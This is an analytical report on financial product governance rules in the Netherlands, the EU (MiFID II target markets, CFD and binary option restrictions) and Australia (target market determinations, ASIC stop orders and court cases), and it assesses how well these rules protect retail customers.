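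A lender doesn't need a survey to discover arrears, because it knows every month who hasn't paid. The weakness is in the wording of Article 32, which requires a review "periodically" or when there is reason for one, and leaves the firm to decide whether there is. If lenders had been required to set a review trigger in advance, such as 10% of loans in arrears, they would have found it much harder to argue that 26% was no reason for a review.

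Firms that sell other companies' products depend on the developer to tell them who a product is for, and one trade association wanted more of this information. Interviewees also said that sellers were passing less information back to developers. Van Mil and colleagues point out that the Dutch ban on commission had changed the traditional relationship between sellers and developers.

### Why the evaluators couldn't measure the effect

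Van Mil and colleagues concluded that Article 32 helps reduce the chance that plainly bad financial products reach the market. They based this on the products in AFM's annual reports and on firms' accounts of ideas they had changed or dropped. They also concluded that the rule hadn't fully achieved its aim, because some firms had no proper process and questionable products still appeared.

The evaluators couldn't say how large the reduction was, because they had no baseline and too much else had changed around the same time. The ban on commission for complex products took effect on the same day as Article 32. A general duty of care and stricter professional standards for advisers followed a year later. Tax changes made interest-only mortgages unattractive, and mergers, low interest rates and digital sales reduced the range of products. Complaints to the financial complaints body, Kifid, had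 fallen, but the evaluators didn't attribute that to the rule either, since many complaints concern communication or treatment rather than the product.

The evaluators' conclusion seems right to me, though limited. The changes to car loans and savings penalties are real, and AFM used the rule to get them. But most of the evidence comes from the regulator that enforces the rule and from firms that want to be seen obeying it. AFM could have collected product files from a random sample of firms in 2012 and again in 2015, which would have cost little and shown at least whether the files improved. The evaluators recommended no change to the text of the law. They thought the problems lay in how firms applied it, particularly smaller firms and those reviewing old products, and that AFM would have to keep monitoring this.

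### Cost and narrower choice

The government originally assumed that banks and insurers would have no extra costs, because they already had procedures. A 2012 estimate for 175 fund managers, each launching five products a year, put their combined costs at €4.15 million a year over the first five years, or about €4,700 per product. A 2015 study by the accountancy firm EY put the annual cost of complying when introducing new lending products at €47,500. Van Mil and colleagues didn't measure actual costs, but they thought the early estimates looked optimistic.

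Firms complained most about running the whole process for simple products. Some said that doing so for home contents or car insurance was like firing a cannon at a mosquito. The law allows a lighter process for such products, and AFM says it accepts one. The evaluators couldn't tell whether firms hadn't understood this, were being overcautious, or had found AFM more demanding in practice than it claimed.

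The other objection is that customers now have less choice, as interviewees described a market with fewer and more standardised products. That makes products easier to compare, and vulnerable customers are less likely to come across a dangerous one, but it also gives firms fewer ways to compete. Some interviewees thought that investment-linked insurance would still suit some customers, but firms had stopped launching it, partly because it might damage their reputation. Others feared that customers would look for riskier products elsewhere, though the only concrete example was cryptocurrency.

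Firms also worried that the rule was turning into approval in advance, which AFM had called unworkable. Some voluntarily show new products to AFM before launch. They don't need its permission, but several felt they had little freedom to disagree with its comments. A firm that goes ahead anyway may have to go to court to prove it was right, and dropping the product is easier. The evaluators found no specific case in which this had kept a valuable innovation off the market. Such a case would have been hard to find, for the same reason that they couldn't count the bad products nobody proposed.

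### Scenario guidance and data requests since 2024

Eleven years after the rule took effect, firms were still struggling with scenario analysis. AFM's *Scenario analyses from a customer perspective* (2024) reports that they usually carry it out from the company's point of view. For example, a firm might test its profit margin in several scenarios without looking at how the costs would affect customers.

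The difference matters for an equity release mortgage, in which older homeowners borrow against their house and let the interest build up. On a loan of €100,000 at 4%, the debt after 20 years is about €219,000. At 6% it is about €321,000. The lender's margin could be the same in both cases, but at 6% the customer may have used up most of the house's value. AFM suggests that a lender that finds this in its analysis could reduce the maximum loan as a share of the home's value. It also warns that giving customers more information isn't always a solution.

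Another of its examples concerns someone who isn't a customer. A pensioner takes out an equity release mortgage and later meets a new partner, who moves in. When the pensioner dies, the partner has no right to the house and has to leave. The partner would never appear in the lender's sales data or satisfaction surveys, so the lender finds the problem only if it thinks through what is likely to happen in its customers' lives.

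Under the guidance, firms should record why they chose certain scenarios, what the results were and what they did about them. A firm that decides against further analysis should also record why. The guidance isn't law, but it makes it harder for a firm to leave out an awkward scenario without anyone noticing.

AFM received 18 responses to its draft and answered them in its *Feedback Statement* (2024). Some respondents argued that the draft prescribed a method when the rule was supposed to leave the method open, and AFM softened some of the wording. Others said that events such as divorce or unemployment were a matter for the adviser who meets the customer. AFM disagreed, saying that the developer has to identify such risks in advance and the adviser then considers them for each customer. PPI is a good argument for AFM's position, because lenders relied on the sales conversation to cover eligibility,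 and it often didn't.

AFM has also begun to collect some of the information that the 2020 evaluators lacked. After a pilot in 2022, it sent life insurers an information request in September 2025. AFM's *Specificatiedocument Informatieverzoek PARP voor levensverzekeringsproducten* (2025) required insurers to report how often they review each product they had developed and actively sold since 2013, when and why they last reviewed it, and when the next review is due. This includes products they no longer sell if customers still hold them. Products withdrawn before 2013 remain exempt, but insurers may report on them voluntarily, according to AFM's *Veelgestelde Vragen Informatieverzoek PARP voor levensverzekeringsproducten* (2025).

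Banks and lenders received a similar request in June 2026, set out in AFM's *Specificatie informatieverzoek PARP bancaire- en kredietproducten* (2026). They must also report the number of contracts and the amount outstanding at the end of 2024 and 2025, so AFM can see which products are growing without a recent review. AFM could use this data to find a lender that has never held a review, which was close to impossible when it relied on complaints and other signals. The data won't show whether a review was any good. The form for banks and lenders also leaves out the question about why the last review took place, so AFM can't tell from it whether a lender was responding to a rise in arrears or following its calendar.

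## EU target market rules for investments

Product governance became EU law for investments in January 2018, five years after the Dutch rule for banks and insurers. The second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires firms that design or sell investments to define a target market for each product. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the national regulators that enforce the directive. In the first year, ESMA banned one product and restricted another that firms were selling to the general public, although the target market duty already applied to both.

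### What firms have to define

ESMA's guidelines, first published in 2017, divide the target market into five categories:

- the type of client, meaning ordinary "retail" clients, professionals, or the large institutions that the law calls eligible counterparties
- the knowledge and experience a buyer needs
- the buyer's financial situation, especially how much she could afford to lose
- her tolerance for risk
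- her objectives and needs, including how long she can leave the money invested

Suppose a bank designs a six-year note whose return depends on a share index and that repays less than the buyer invested if the index falls by more than 40%. The bank could define the target market as people who understand index-linked payouts, can afford a large loss, accept that risk and won't need the money for six years. "Retail clients seeking growth" would be a poorer definition. The bank must also define a negative target market, which here would include anyone saving for a house deposit next year.

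Two analyses should shape the target market definition. A scenario analysis may show that the note does very badly in a falling market, so that it suits only people with a high tolerance for risk. A charging analysis checks whether the costs fit the target market and leave a reasonable return. If the note is expected to earn 4% a year before charges, and charges take three percentage points, €10,000 grows to about €10,600 over six years instead of about €12,700. The bank would then have to cut the charges or reconsider who the note is for.

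The manufacturer rarely meets the buyers, so it defines only a potential target market, based on what it knows about the product. The distributor then uses its own client data to define the actual target market within those limits. If a savings bank with mostly retired customers finds that the note suits none of them, it should not offer the note.

Both firms must review the product periodically, and the distributor should report its sales to the manufacturer, including those outside the target market. Otherwise the manufacturer can't tell whether the note reached the people it was designed for.

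These duties add to the older checks on each sale. An adviser must check that a product suits the client. A broker selling a complex product without advice only has to ask about the client's knowledge and experience. If these are inadequate, the broker can warn the client and still make the sale. The broker may know nothing about the client's savings or debts, and so be unable to tell whether the client fits most of the target market definition.

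### The 2021 review of 214 firms

In 2021, ESMA organised a joint review in which 26 national authorities examined how 115 banks and 99 investment firms were applying the rules. Most were distributors, and about a third both made and sold products. Each authority chose which firms to examine, using criteria such as client numbers, market share, revenue and evidence from earlier investigations (ESMA, 2022). The sample therefore probably leaned towards large firms and those already under suspicion. ESMA published no percentages with its main findings, so the findings don't show what share of firms complied.

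Firms generally defined a target market using the five categories, but some treated this as a formality and wrote definitions that were too general or used unclear terms. ESMA's *Review of the Guidelines on MiFID II product governance requirements* (2022), a consultation paper that followed the review, describes the faults in more detail. Some firms merged clients' financial position with their risk tolerance, which would hide clients who are willing to take risks but can't afford to lose money. Others gave all equity funds a single target market. Some defined no target market for certain simple products, which breached the rules. Firms also often gave little or no explanation for their choices.

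Target market definitions didn't always affect who could buy the product. In their distribution strategies, many firms stated only whether they would sell with or without advice. That may be enough for a simple fund, but a firm that sells a complex product without advice needs another way to keep out buyers it doesn't suit. It was also sometimes unclear whether firms used their scenario analyses to define the target market. The AFM found much the same problem in the Netherlands.

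Some firms reviewed their products too rarely or too narrowly. Some left out the figure for sales outside the target market, which is probably the most useful one in such a review. A significant number of distributors sent information to manufacturers only when asked.

The review covered firms' procedures and definitions but not their clients' investment results, so it can't show whether the rules reduced investors' losses.

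### What the 2023 guidelines changed

ESMA responded with its *Guidelines on MiFID II product governance requirements* (2023). Firms should now document and justify their choices, including the target market and the distribution strategy. They should define their terms, keep the five categories separate, and consider the scenario and charging analyses. They may still group similar products, but should check and record that each one belongs in its group.

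Under the guidelines, a distributor that offers a complex product without advice should also consider extra measures, such as supplying it only when a client asks or not advertising it. ESMA singles out trading apps that use game-like features to push people to trade as often as possible, which it says is never in the client's interest. ESMA had proposed in its consultation that distributors send manufacturers information relevant to reviews without waiting for a request.

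In the same consultation, ESMA took the view that distributors don't have to review a product after they stop selling it, even if clients still hold it. That saves work, but a client could hold a six-year note that the distributor stopped reviewing after the first year.

ESMA's stakeholder group warned that if target market definitions became too detailed, only distributors in the same corporate group as the manufacturer would be able to apply them, and independent sellers would lose out. It also feared that cautious firms would keep riskier products for wealthy private banking clients. ESMA replied that national authorities had seen no such excessive restriction in 2021, and that the greater danger was complex products reaching the mass market. The reply is reasonable, but a review of procedures might easily miss investors whom firms had turned away.

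ESMA expected the benefits of the new guidelines to outweigh the costs of compliance, but didn't put a figure on either.

### Contracts for difference and binary options

A contract for difference (CFD) lets a customer bet on the price of something, such as a currency or a share, without owning it. She puts down a deposit, called margin, and takes the gains or losses on a much larger sum. With €1,000 and leverage of 100:1 she controls a position of €100,000, so a 1% move against her loses her the whole deposit. Providers normally charge fees on the full position, so a fee of 0.1% would cost her €100, a tenth of her deposit, before the price had moved. A binary option typically pays a fixed sum if, say, a share is above a certain price at a certain time, and otherwise the customer loses her stake.

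National regulators found that 74 to 89% of retail CFD accounts typically lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per investor, according to ESMA's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018). They also found consistent losses on binary options, though ESMA (2018) gave no percentage. The French regulator, AMF (2019), put the average loss in France at €10,887 between 2009 and 2013. People who traded more lost more, and those who kept trading showed no sign of learning. The proportion of people who lost money barely changed from year to year while share and commodity prices rose and fell, which suggests that the product, and not just the timing, caused the losses.

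ESMA banned the sale of binary options to retail clients from 2 July 2018, and restricted CFDs from 1 August. The main restriction was a limit on leverage:

| What the CFD tracks | Highest leverage | Deposit for a €10,000 position |
|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 | €333 |
| Other currency pairs, gold, major share indices | 20:1 | €500 |
| Other commodities and share indices | 10:1 | €1,000 |
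| Individual shares and anything else | 5:1 | €2,000 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2:1 | €5,000 |

Providers also had to start closing a customer's positions when the money in her account fell below half the required margin. Customers could no longer lose more than their accounts held, which had happened to many when the Swiss franc jumped in January 2015. ESMA banned bonuses and gifts for trading, and required each provider to publish the percentage of its retail accounts that had lost money over the past year.

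ESMA used simulations to set the leverage limits. As AMF explains, it took about ten years of daily prices for most assets and looked for the leverage at which a customer would have a 5% chance of losing half her margin, usually over one day. A CFD provider could have done this scenario analysis from the customer's point of view before ESMA did.

ESMA could impose only temporary measures. It renewed both measures three times and let them expire in July 2019. By then, many national authorities were replacing them with permanent rules, and nearly all had done so by early 2020.

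### What firms said their target market was

Some providers and trade bodies had argued that ESMA should first consider the effect of the new product governance rules. They had a point, because the loss figures can't be evidence that target market rules had failed. The French losses date from years before MiFID II applied, and ESMA announced its measures less than three months after the rules took effect.

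The stronger evidence is how firms interpreted the new duty. Some providers told ESMA that CFDs with leverage as high as 100:1 were appropriate for retail clients and that the target market was a mass market. Several firms kept selling on that basis after January 2018. The AMF disagreed with their definition of the target market, but concluded that the rules still gave firms "a broad margin of discretion". It added that a target market rule covers who buys a product, not features such as high leverage or bonuses.

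Authorities could have challenged the providers one by one, since MiFID II lets them suspend sales by a firm that breaks the product approval rules. The AMF thought this would take too long to prevent further harm, because the problem lay in the product and the business model rather than in a few bad firms.

Like PPI lenders, CFD providers stood to lose much of their market if they defined it honestly, so their own definitions were a poor safeguard. Some also took the other side of their customers' trades without hedging, so they gained directly when customers lost. A regulator can deal with this by setting limits itself, or by requiring the firm to publish a figure that is hard to dispute. A firm would find it hard to describe a product as suitable for the general public next to a warning that 80% of accounts lose money. The percentage of accounts losing money would also be a good trigger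 for a review.

Under ESMA's 2023 guidelines, the target market for a CFD should be very small or empty. It may include only speculators who understand the risks and are "able and prepared to lose money, on average". If a manufacturer finds that nobody fits this description, it should not release the product. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) also told firms to expect a narrow target market for other leveraged products.

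### Smaller losses, but similar odds

The restrictions reduced the harm from CFDs but did not make them a good investment. ESMA (2020) reported that the number of retail accounts, trading volume and the money in those accounts all fell from a year earlier. Costs were significantly lower, and accounts went into debt less often and by smaller amounts, but the share of profitable accounts stayed broadly stable. Changes in the markets and in who was trading also affect these comparisons, as ESMA acknowledged when it first renewed the CFD measure. By contrast, the authorised retail market for binary options disappeared.

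Some customers moved outside the retail limits. More customers asked for professional status, which exempts them from the limits, and some providers advertised this option, according to ESMA's *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1636 of 23 October 2018* (2018). Some firms outside the EU approached European customers directly, and some EU providers offered to move accounts to a sister company abroad. A limit that applies only to "retail clients" gives firms a reason to reclassify people, so authorities also have to monitor reclassification.

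### The complaint that the rules are too heavy

Many in the industry think that EU investor protection has gone too far. In May 2025 ESMA asked for evidence on what keeps ordinary people from investing, and 96 respondents replied. *ESMA Finally Admits MiFID II Rules Are Too Complex and Too Costly* (Chmiel, 2026) gives some figures from the resulting report. Clients may receive 50 to 100 pages before signing a contract. Firms spend a good deal of money producing these documents, but only 1 to 10% of online clients open the short one that is supposed to explain the product.

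The headline goes further than ESMA (2026), which described the report as an initial assessment, not a final position. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *ESMA report on the retail investor journey*, summarised the report's central conclusion: no single obstacle keeps people out of the markets. Low financial literacy, distrust, tax and a preference for bank deposits all play a part. ESMA (2026) nevertheless announced in March that it plans to simplify disclosure and the checks on individual clients.

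The main complaints Chmiel reports are about disclosure, suitability questionnaires and sustainability questions, not target markets. A regulator could cut unread disclosure, which is a burden with little benefit, without weakening target market definitions, which can protect clients who never read them.

In 2024 and 2025, 29 authorities jointly reviewed 245 firms, looking only at sustainability requirements. The findings give some support to both sides. ESMA (2026) reported that most firms had found ways to define a product's sustainability goals, but some definitions were too vague to match products with clients. Few firms considered whether a product without sustainability features was wrong for clients who wanted them. Some had built their questionnaires around the products they already sold, so clients might never get the chance to ask for more than those products offered.

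ESMA accepted that the legal framework was complex and changing. It asked national authorities to talk to firms about these problems before taking enforcement action, except in cases of clear breaches or mis-selling. This is fair to firms whose rules may soon change, but vague target markets were also one of the main findings in 2021.

The EU is changing the law through its Retail Investment Strategy, a reform meant to get more people investing. Lawmakers had reached a political agreement on the text by March 2026. The reform advanced again in June, although member states were divided and there were concerns that key conditions for approval still needed proper attention (Mitra, 2026, *Member states split over EU retail strategy*). ESMA says that it will consider the sustainability findings in any related update of its product governance guidelines, and that it wants to simplify the rules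 where appropriate.

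## Public target market statements and stop orders in Australia

Since 5 October 2021, Australian firms have had to publish a target market for a broad range of retail financial products, including funds, insurance and credit cards. The EU rules also require a target market, but firms don't have to publish it. The regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can order a firm to stop selling a product whose published statement is inadequate. By September 2024 it had issued 88 stop orders under these rules, according to ASIC's *Design and distribution obligations* (2024).

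The rules go back to a 2014 inquiry into the financial system, and Parliament passed them in 2019. Jackman's (2024) Federal Court judgment in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v American Express Australia Limited* quotes the government's reasons, which are close to those the FSA gave after the PPI scandal. The government said disclosure often fails because products are complex, customers lose interest and firms' interests differ from theirs. It added that financial advice might not be enough, since some people never seek advice and others get bad advice.

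### What the law requires

Before anyone sells a product, its issuer (the Australian term for the manufacturer) must write a target market determination. This describes the customers the product is for and sets distribution conditions, which limit how distributors may sell it. It also lists review triggers and the kinds of information distributors must report to the issuer, a requirement covered in ASIC's *FAQs design and distribution obligations for advice licensees and financial advisers*.

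A determination has to pass two tests. First, buyers must be likely to belong to the target market if distributors follow the conditions. Second, the product must be likely to suit the objectives, finances and needs of people in that market. A fund that lends to property developers and can't return anyone's money for three years would fail the second test if its target market included retirees who may need their savings next year. It would fail the first if the issuer excluded those retirees but let anyone buy through a website without answering any questions.

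Issuers and distributors must then take reasonable steps to keep sales consistent with the determination. If a review trigger occurs, the issuer has at most ten business days to review the determination. If it misses that deadline, it must stop selling until the review is done. The same rule applies to any event that reasonably suggests the determination is no longer appropriate, even if the issuer did not list it as a trigger. This duty is therefore much harder to avoid than the Dutch one, which leaves this judgement to the firm.

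ASIC can make an interim stop order within days, without going to court. It must be satisfied that the issuer has broken the rules, according to the law firm Mallesons' *ASIC flexing its DDO powers and cracking down on target market determinations*. ASIC can also sue, and in 2022 the maximum penalty for each breach was the greatest of A$11.1 million, three times the firm's benefit from the breach, and 10% of its annual turnover, with this last amount capped at A$555 million.

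A target market determination is only part of a trade-off record. It describes the customers the product suits, but the issuer doesn't have to publish how it weighed their interests against its own profit.

### Twenty-six products in nine months

ASIC began a broad review of investment products in 2022 because it was concerned that people were buying investments too risky for them. According to ASIC's *Design and distribution obligations* (2023), staff started with about 3,650 managed funds, looked for mismatches between the determinations and data on returns, volatility and assets, and then examined about 75 funds more closely. They also identified 119 offers of other investments, such as company shares and debentures, reviewed the determinations for 35 of them and took action on 14. ASIC looked for risky cases, so these figures don't measure how common bad determinations were.

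In about nine months, ASIC issued stop orders on 26 products from 18 issuers. ASIC (2023) said the products represented A$6.6 billion invested by the public, but its breakdown shows that A$609 million of this was money issuers were still trying to raise. The issuers ranged from small firms to big fund managers such as Perpetual. Most of the orders involved several faults.

| Fault in the determination | Stop orders | Example | Change after ASIC stepped in |
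|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong risk profile | 21 | A fund holding private loans, property projects and leveraged positions understated its risk | Only investors with a "very high" risk profile remained in the target market |
| Wrong timeframe or withdrawal needs | 18 | A fixed-term product with very limited withdrawal rights included people who needed to withdraw | The issuer excluded them |
| Target market too broad | 15 | A product that paid little or no income included people seeking income | The issuer excluded them |
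| Missing or poor distribution conditions | 13 | A residential property fund with a narrow target market set no conditions | The issuer added screening questions |
| Misused template | 13 | A fund with a single asset kept the template's limit of 25% of an investor's portfolio | The issuer proposed 5%, then withdrew the product |
| Wrong share of the investor's portfolio | 10 | A fund investing in very small companies suggested up to 75% | The issuer cut the limit to 10% |

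Ten of the orders involved issuers that had relied only on the industry's Standard Risk Measure, which estimates how many years out of 20 a fund is likely to lose money, but not how much it would lose in those years. Suppose a fund that makes private loans earns 6% a year for 19 years, then loses 80% in the twentieth when its borrowers default. It has only one losing year, but an investor who put in A$10,000 at the start ends up with about A$6,050.

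Most issuers used a template, usually one from the Financial Services Council, an industry body. Templates save work and make determinations easier to compare, but the Council's let issuers mark a group of customers as "potentially" in the target market, which ASIC found too vague. Some issuers kept the preset categories without checking whether they fitted the product. One used them for a fund whose only asset had extreme price swings.

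An issuer knows without research whether its fund pays income or allows withdrawals. Because determinations are public, ASIC could find many of these contradictions without the visits and mystery shopping that the FSA had needed for PPI.

### Repairs to the document

After the 26 orders, 12 issuers amended 18 determinations and five withdrew seven products. ASIC also reported lifting 22 orders after receiving revised determinations. These counts seem to overlap, since at least one issuer revised its determination and then withdrew the product. In about a quarter of the cases the issuer withdrew the product, and in most of the others it improved the determination. None of the changes ASIC describes altered a fund's assets, fees or withdrawal terms.

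A better target market determination can still change who buys a product. The fund investing in very small companies cut the maximum suitable holding from 75% to 10% of a customer's investable money, or from A$150,000 to A$20,000 for someone with A$200,000 to invest. But ASIC doesn't expect customers to read determinations, so the new limit protects them only if distributors apply it. The residential property fund is a clearer example because its new questions could turn away unsuitable buyers. Thirteen orders involved missing or inadequate distribution conditions, so a fair number of the changes probably affected sales as well as wording. To know whether they did, we would need figures on who bought these products before and after the orders, which the review doesn't have.

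A stop order also does little for people who have already invested, and the funds that ASIC stopped held about A$6 billion. Those investors depend on the issuer's later reviews. ASIC examined 12 fund issuers and found weaknesses in their reviews. The issuers' committees were active while writing the determination but generally inactive after launch, and some review triggers were too vague. All 12 issuers expected that a review might lead them to change a fund, its determination or its distribution, but none had a plan for closing a fund.

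By September 2024 ASIC had revoked all but one of its 88 orders, because the firms had either addressed its concerns or withdrawn the products. The remaining order covered credit sold by Coral Coast, whose customers repaid it through Centrepay, a government service that deducts payments from welfare benefits. ASIC found that these arrangements put people in Coral Coast's target market at risk of financial hardship. A narrower definition of that market would have been little use, because the people at risk were the intended customers.

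A target market can also be too narrow. Several Australian banks had reserved low-fee accounts for customers who held a government concession card, which excluded people who were eligible for a card but didn't have one. After ASIC looked into banking for Indigenous customers, the banks extended the target market to everyone eligible for a card. Stop orders are much less likely to expose this kind of mistake, because ASIC mainly uses them to keep products away from people.

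### Questionnaires that coach customers

ASIC next checked whether firms were keeping to their determinations. Between October 2023 and August 2024, it reviewed 19 issuers of products with narrow target markets, including high-risk funds, CFDs, personal loans and funeral insurance. Practice had improved since 2023. All 19 had policies or procedures for keeping sales within the target market, and none still asked customers simply to certify that they belonged to it. Issuers did less mass advertising of risky products, although one CFD firm still sponsored well-known sports teams.

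All 19 firms screened customers with a questionnaire, and many of the questionnaires were easy to pass. Some asked only yes-or-no questions that all had the same right answer. Others printed the right answer beside the question, or asked customers how long they wanted to invest just after warning them that anyone with a short timeframe would be refused. Staff at some firms phoned customers to explain difficult questions, and the customers then changed their answers and qualified. One CFD firm asked customers who said they were unemployed to confirm that they had enough money to live on. Another let customers who wanted a safe investment continue if they confirmed they understood that CFD traders need a high tolerance for risk.

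Allowing repeated attempts lets more unsuitable applicants pass. ASIC issued two stop orders against a CFD firm that prompted applicants to reconsider their answers, allowed two failed attempts and then locked them out for only 24 hours. Suppose 1,000 unsuitable people apply and each has a one in five chance of passing by guesswork. About 200 would pass on the first attempt. If the rest kept trying with the same odds, about 360 would have passed after two attempts and 590 after four. They could make all four attempts by the second day. The firm's prompts would presumably raise the odds. A fund issuer had set no limit on attempts, but after ASIC objected, it agreed to allow one every 60 days.

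A questionnaire that steers customers toward the accepted answers may be worse than none, because the firm's records then show every buyer as suitable. The tick-box statements of customers' needs in PPI sales had the same defect. Firms could detect the problem by comparing customers' answers with their later outcomes, but most of the 19 firms did little or nothing to test outcomes after a sale.

Some examples were better. One CFD firm reviewed a product if the percentage of accounts losing money rose by 10% in a year. Another contacted customers who had said they would make only small trades and then made large ones. One firm noticed that many applicants for a high-risk product were failing its questionnaire, and was considering a lower-risk product for them. If it went ahead, the screening would have led to a product that suited more people.

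Only four of the 88 stop orders concerned failures to take reasonable steps, and all four involved poor questionnaires. ASIC can read a bad determination on a website, but it has to ask firms for information to find out how they sell their products. ASIC had also started five court cases against firms by September 2024, and two of them show how a determination that looks reasonable can have little effect inside a firm.

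### American Express and the discount at the till

American Express offered two credit cards with David Jones, a department store chain. Customers applied for 80 to 90% of the cards in its shops. Staff offered shoppers 10 to 30% off their purchases if they applied for a card and received at least conditional approval. Shoppers with conditional approval also got credit to spend in the store that day, but many never supplied the extra information required for a permanent card. American Express knew that some people might want only the discount and that others hadn't realised they were applying for a credit card with an annual fee.

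The determinations described the target market as people who wanted to buy on credit with a card that earned points and David Jones benefits, which is almost the same as saying that the card suited anyone who wanted it. An internal assessment written before the determinations took effect called attrition, by which staff meant cancelled applications, the product's "achilles heel", and attributed it to selling in shops. This was the right warning sign, but American Express never turned it into a workable review trigger. The closest trigger was "abnormal cancellation rates", which covered only one of the two cards and didn't specify a number.

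The firm had data showing that an average of 52% of applications in 2020 ended in cancellation, and the target for 2021 was 35%. A working group from the two companies met monthly to discuss the problem until it paused in January 2022. The product manager was supposed to decide whether a review was due, but the people who held that post didn't attend the meetings and didn't know who was responsible for the decision. The director who did attend knew about the review triggers but never considered whether the cancellations called for a review.

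By 11 May 2022 the monthly rate had reached 60%. American Express should have reviewed the determinations or stopped issuing the cards within ten business days, but it kept issuing them until 5 July. During the 41 days of the breach it received 4,146 applications in shops and issued 830 cards from them. The court imposed a penalty of A$8 million, or about A$9,600 for each of those cards. The maximum for a single breach was about A$146 million. There was no evidence of measurable losses to customers, and American Express made no significant profit from the breach. Some people who took the discount and abandoned their applications may have benefited.

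ASIC relied on the wider duty to act on any circumstance that would reasonably suggest a determination is no longer appropriate, and didn't argue that American Express's own review trigger had occurred. The vague trigger therefore gave the company no protection. The duty also covers an issuer that should have realised there was a problem but didn't.

But the judgment exposed a gap in the duty to tell distributors to stop selling, which applies only if the issuer actually knows that its determination may be out of date. ASIC and American Express jointly submitted that the firm had broken this duty too and proposed a total penalty of A$10.8 million. Justice Jackman rejected their reading of the law and imposed the A$8 million they had agreed as an alternative. An issuer whose staff don't understand the rules can therefore break its own duty to stop selling without being required to warn its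 distributors.

American Express has since adopted a policy that specifies who decides when a trigger has occurred. Product managers must also present their figures at a monthly meeting.

### Firstmac and its term deposit customers

Firstmac, a large mortgage lender, had customers with term deposits, which paid interest for a fixed period and carried a guarantee. From about 2012 it encouraged them to move money into High Livez, a fund that invested mainly in securities backed by home loans. The target market determination for High Livez marked two groups in red as outside its target market: people who needed their capital guaranteed and people investing for a short time. Many term deposit customers could easily belong to one or both groups.

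The employee who dealt with these customers emailed them the fund's disclosure document when their deposits were about to mature. She even sent it to people who had told her they wanted a government guarantee or weren't interested in the fund. She never consulted the determination, and nobody had told her to. Senior managers recognised that some depositors might be outside the target market. They thought being able to speak to the employee would help protect these customers, but they didn't know how she dealt with customers. Firstmac had drafted a compliance policy but never finished it or gave it to staff.

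ASIC asked Firstmac about its marketing of the High Livez fund in March 2022, and by April the firm had stopped sending letters to customers whose deposits were maturing. But in August it sent information about the fund to 716 retail customers with term deposits. These mailings and 115 earlier emails amounted to 831 breaches. Downes (2025), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Firstmac Limited (Penalty Hearing)*, found that the firm was "objectively reckless", meaning that it failed to appreciate an obvious risk of harm. ASIC asked for a penalty of A$25 million, Firstmac suggested A$4 million to A$4.5 million, and the court imposed A$8 million.

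Only one customer who received the material invested in High Livez. That customer put in A$50,000 and lost about A$185, and there was no evidence that the mailing had prompted the investment. Justice Downes still considered the risk of harm moderate, because the fund's price fluctuated and any loss of capital would defeat the purpose of someone who wanted a guarantee. A firm can break this duty by sending a disclosure document, even if it sells nothing. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, said in *Firstmac ordered to pay $8 million in penalties* (ASIC, 2025) that the judgment should deter other firms from cross-selling without considering these obligations.

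Firstmac's determination identified the right people to exclude and later served as evidence against the firm, but it had no effect on the mailings because the employee who sent them didn't use it. Firstmac could have asked depositors whether they needed a guarantee before mailing them, which would have been cheap for a firm with more than A$140 million in annual operating income.

### The collapse of Shield and First Guardian

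The customers in those two cases lost little or nothing that a court could measure. Investors in two managed funds, Shield and First Guardian, lost far more, and the determination rules did little to prevent those losses.

Keystone Asset Management ran Shield, which became a registered fund in May 2021. ASIC issued an interim stop order on 5 February 2024, according to Keystone's *Notice to members* (2024). On 21 February, ASIC (2024) issued further orders on the fund's four product disclosure statements, the documents that describe an investment to buyers. ASIC objected to misleading statements about the fund's diversification and to inadequate disclosure of conflicts of interest and performance fees, as the lawyers Daley, Pallone and colleagues explain in *ASIC puts the brakes on defective PDS* (2024). ASIC was therefore using its disclosure powers, although the determination rules had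 been in force for more than two years.

Keystone also halted withdrawals that February, according to ASIC's *Court appoints independent party to verify payments* (2024). It closed the products to new clients on 1 April, and ASIC lifted the stop orders eight days later. In June a court froze Shield's assets at ASIC's request (ASIC, *Federal Court freezes assets of Shield Master Fund*, 2024). The court then gave two Deloitte accountants control of Shield's bank accounts, and ASIC (2024) later reported the appointment of receivers.

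First Guardian's operator, Falcon Capital, suspended applications and withdrawals in May 2024 (ASIC, 2025). The Federal Court froze the fund's assets only in February 2025, nine months later, following an application (ASIC, *Federal Court freezes assets of First Guardian Master Fund*, 2025). ASIC then asked the court to appoint liquidators because it was concerned about how Falcon was managing the fund (ASIC, *Update for investors in the First Guardian Master Fund*, 2025). The court agreed and ordered the liquidators to wind up the fund (ASIC, *Court orders Falcon Capital and the First Guardian Master Fund*, 2025).

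About 6,000 people had invested in First Guardian, some of them with their retirement savings, according to ASIC's *First Guardian Master Fund*. In July 2025, *Investors Locked Out, Directors Locked In* (Chmiel, 2025) described it as a $274 million fund and reported that most investors still couldn't withdraw their money. How much investors lose depends on how much the liquidators recover.

Advisers and investment platforms had links to both funds. Ford (2025), in *ASIC applies to liquidate First Guardian responsible entity*, reported that ASIC was investigating allegations that customers were encouraged to move their pension savings into First Guardian. Netwealth, an investment platform, hosted Falcon Capital's *First Guardian Master Fund (and its Classes) March 2025 Update* (2025) on its website, so some investors presumably held the fund through Netwealth. Two financial advice firms, Venture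 Egg and FSGA, sent letters about Shield in late 2024. ASIC (2024) warned that the letters contained incomplete information and some inaccurate statements.

Shield was presumably among the 3,650 or so registered funds from which ASIC started its review in 2022, but neither fund is named in the list of resulting stop orders. ASIC's method may explain this. It compared each determination with data about the fund, which works when an issuer describes its investments accurately but recommends them to the wrong people. If an issuer exaggerates how diversified its fund is and writes a determination to match, the determination will agree with the data, so someone has to check what the fund owns to find the problem.

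Financial advice can also be a weak safeguard. Issuers commonly restrict a product to people who have received personal advice, or to certain platforms, and banks have used the advice condition for some of their most complex securities. This condition protects customers only if the advice is good. In its 2024 review, ASIC found that issuers relying on it did very little to check that customers had received any advice, and none asked advisers to certify that they had given it. Distributors also send their reports to the issuer, so the reports don't help much if the issuer is at fault.

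The stop orders on Shield probably limited the harm by keeping out new investors. But the fund had been registered for almost three years by then, and a stop order can't recover money already invested. Falcon had closed First Guardian to new money well before ASIC obtained the freeze.

### Stop orders in 2026

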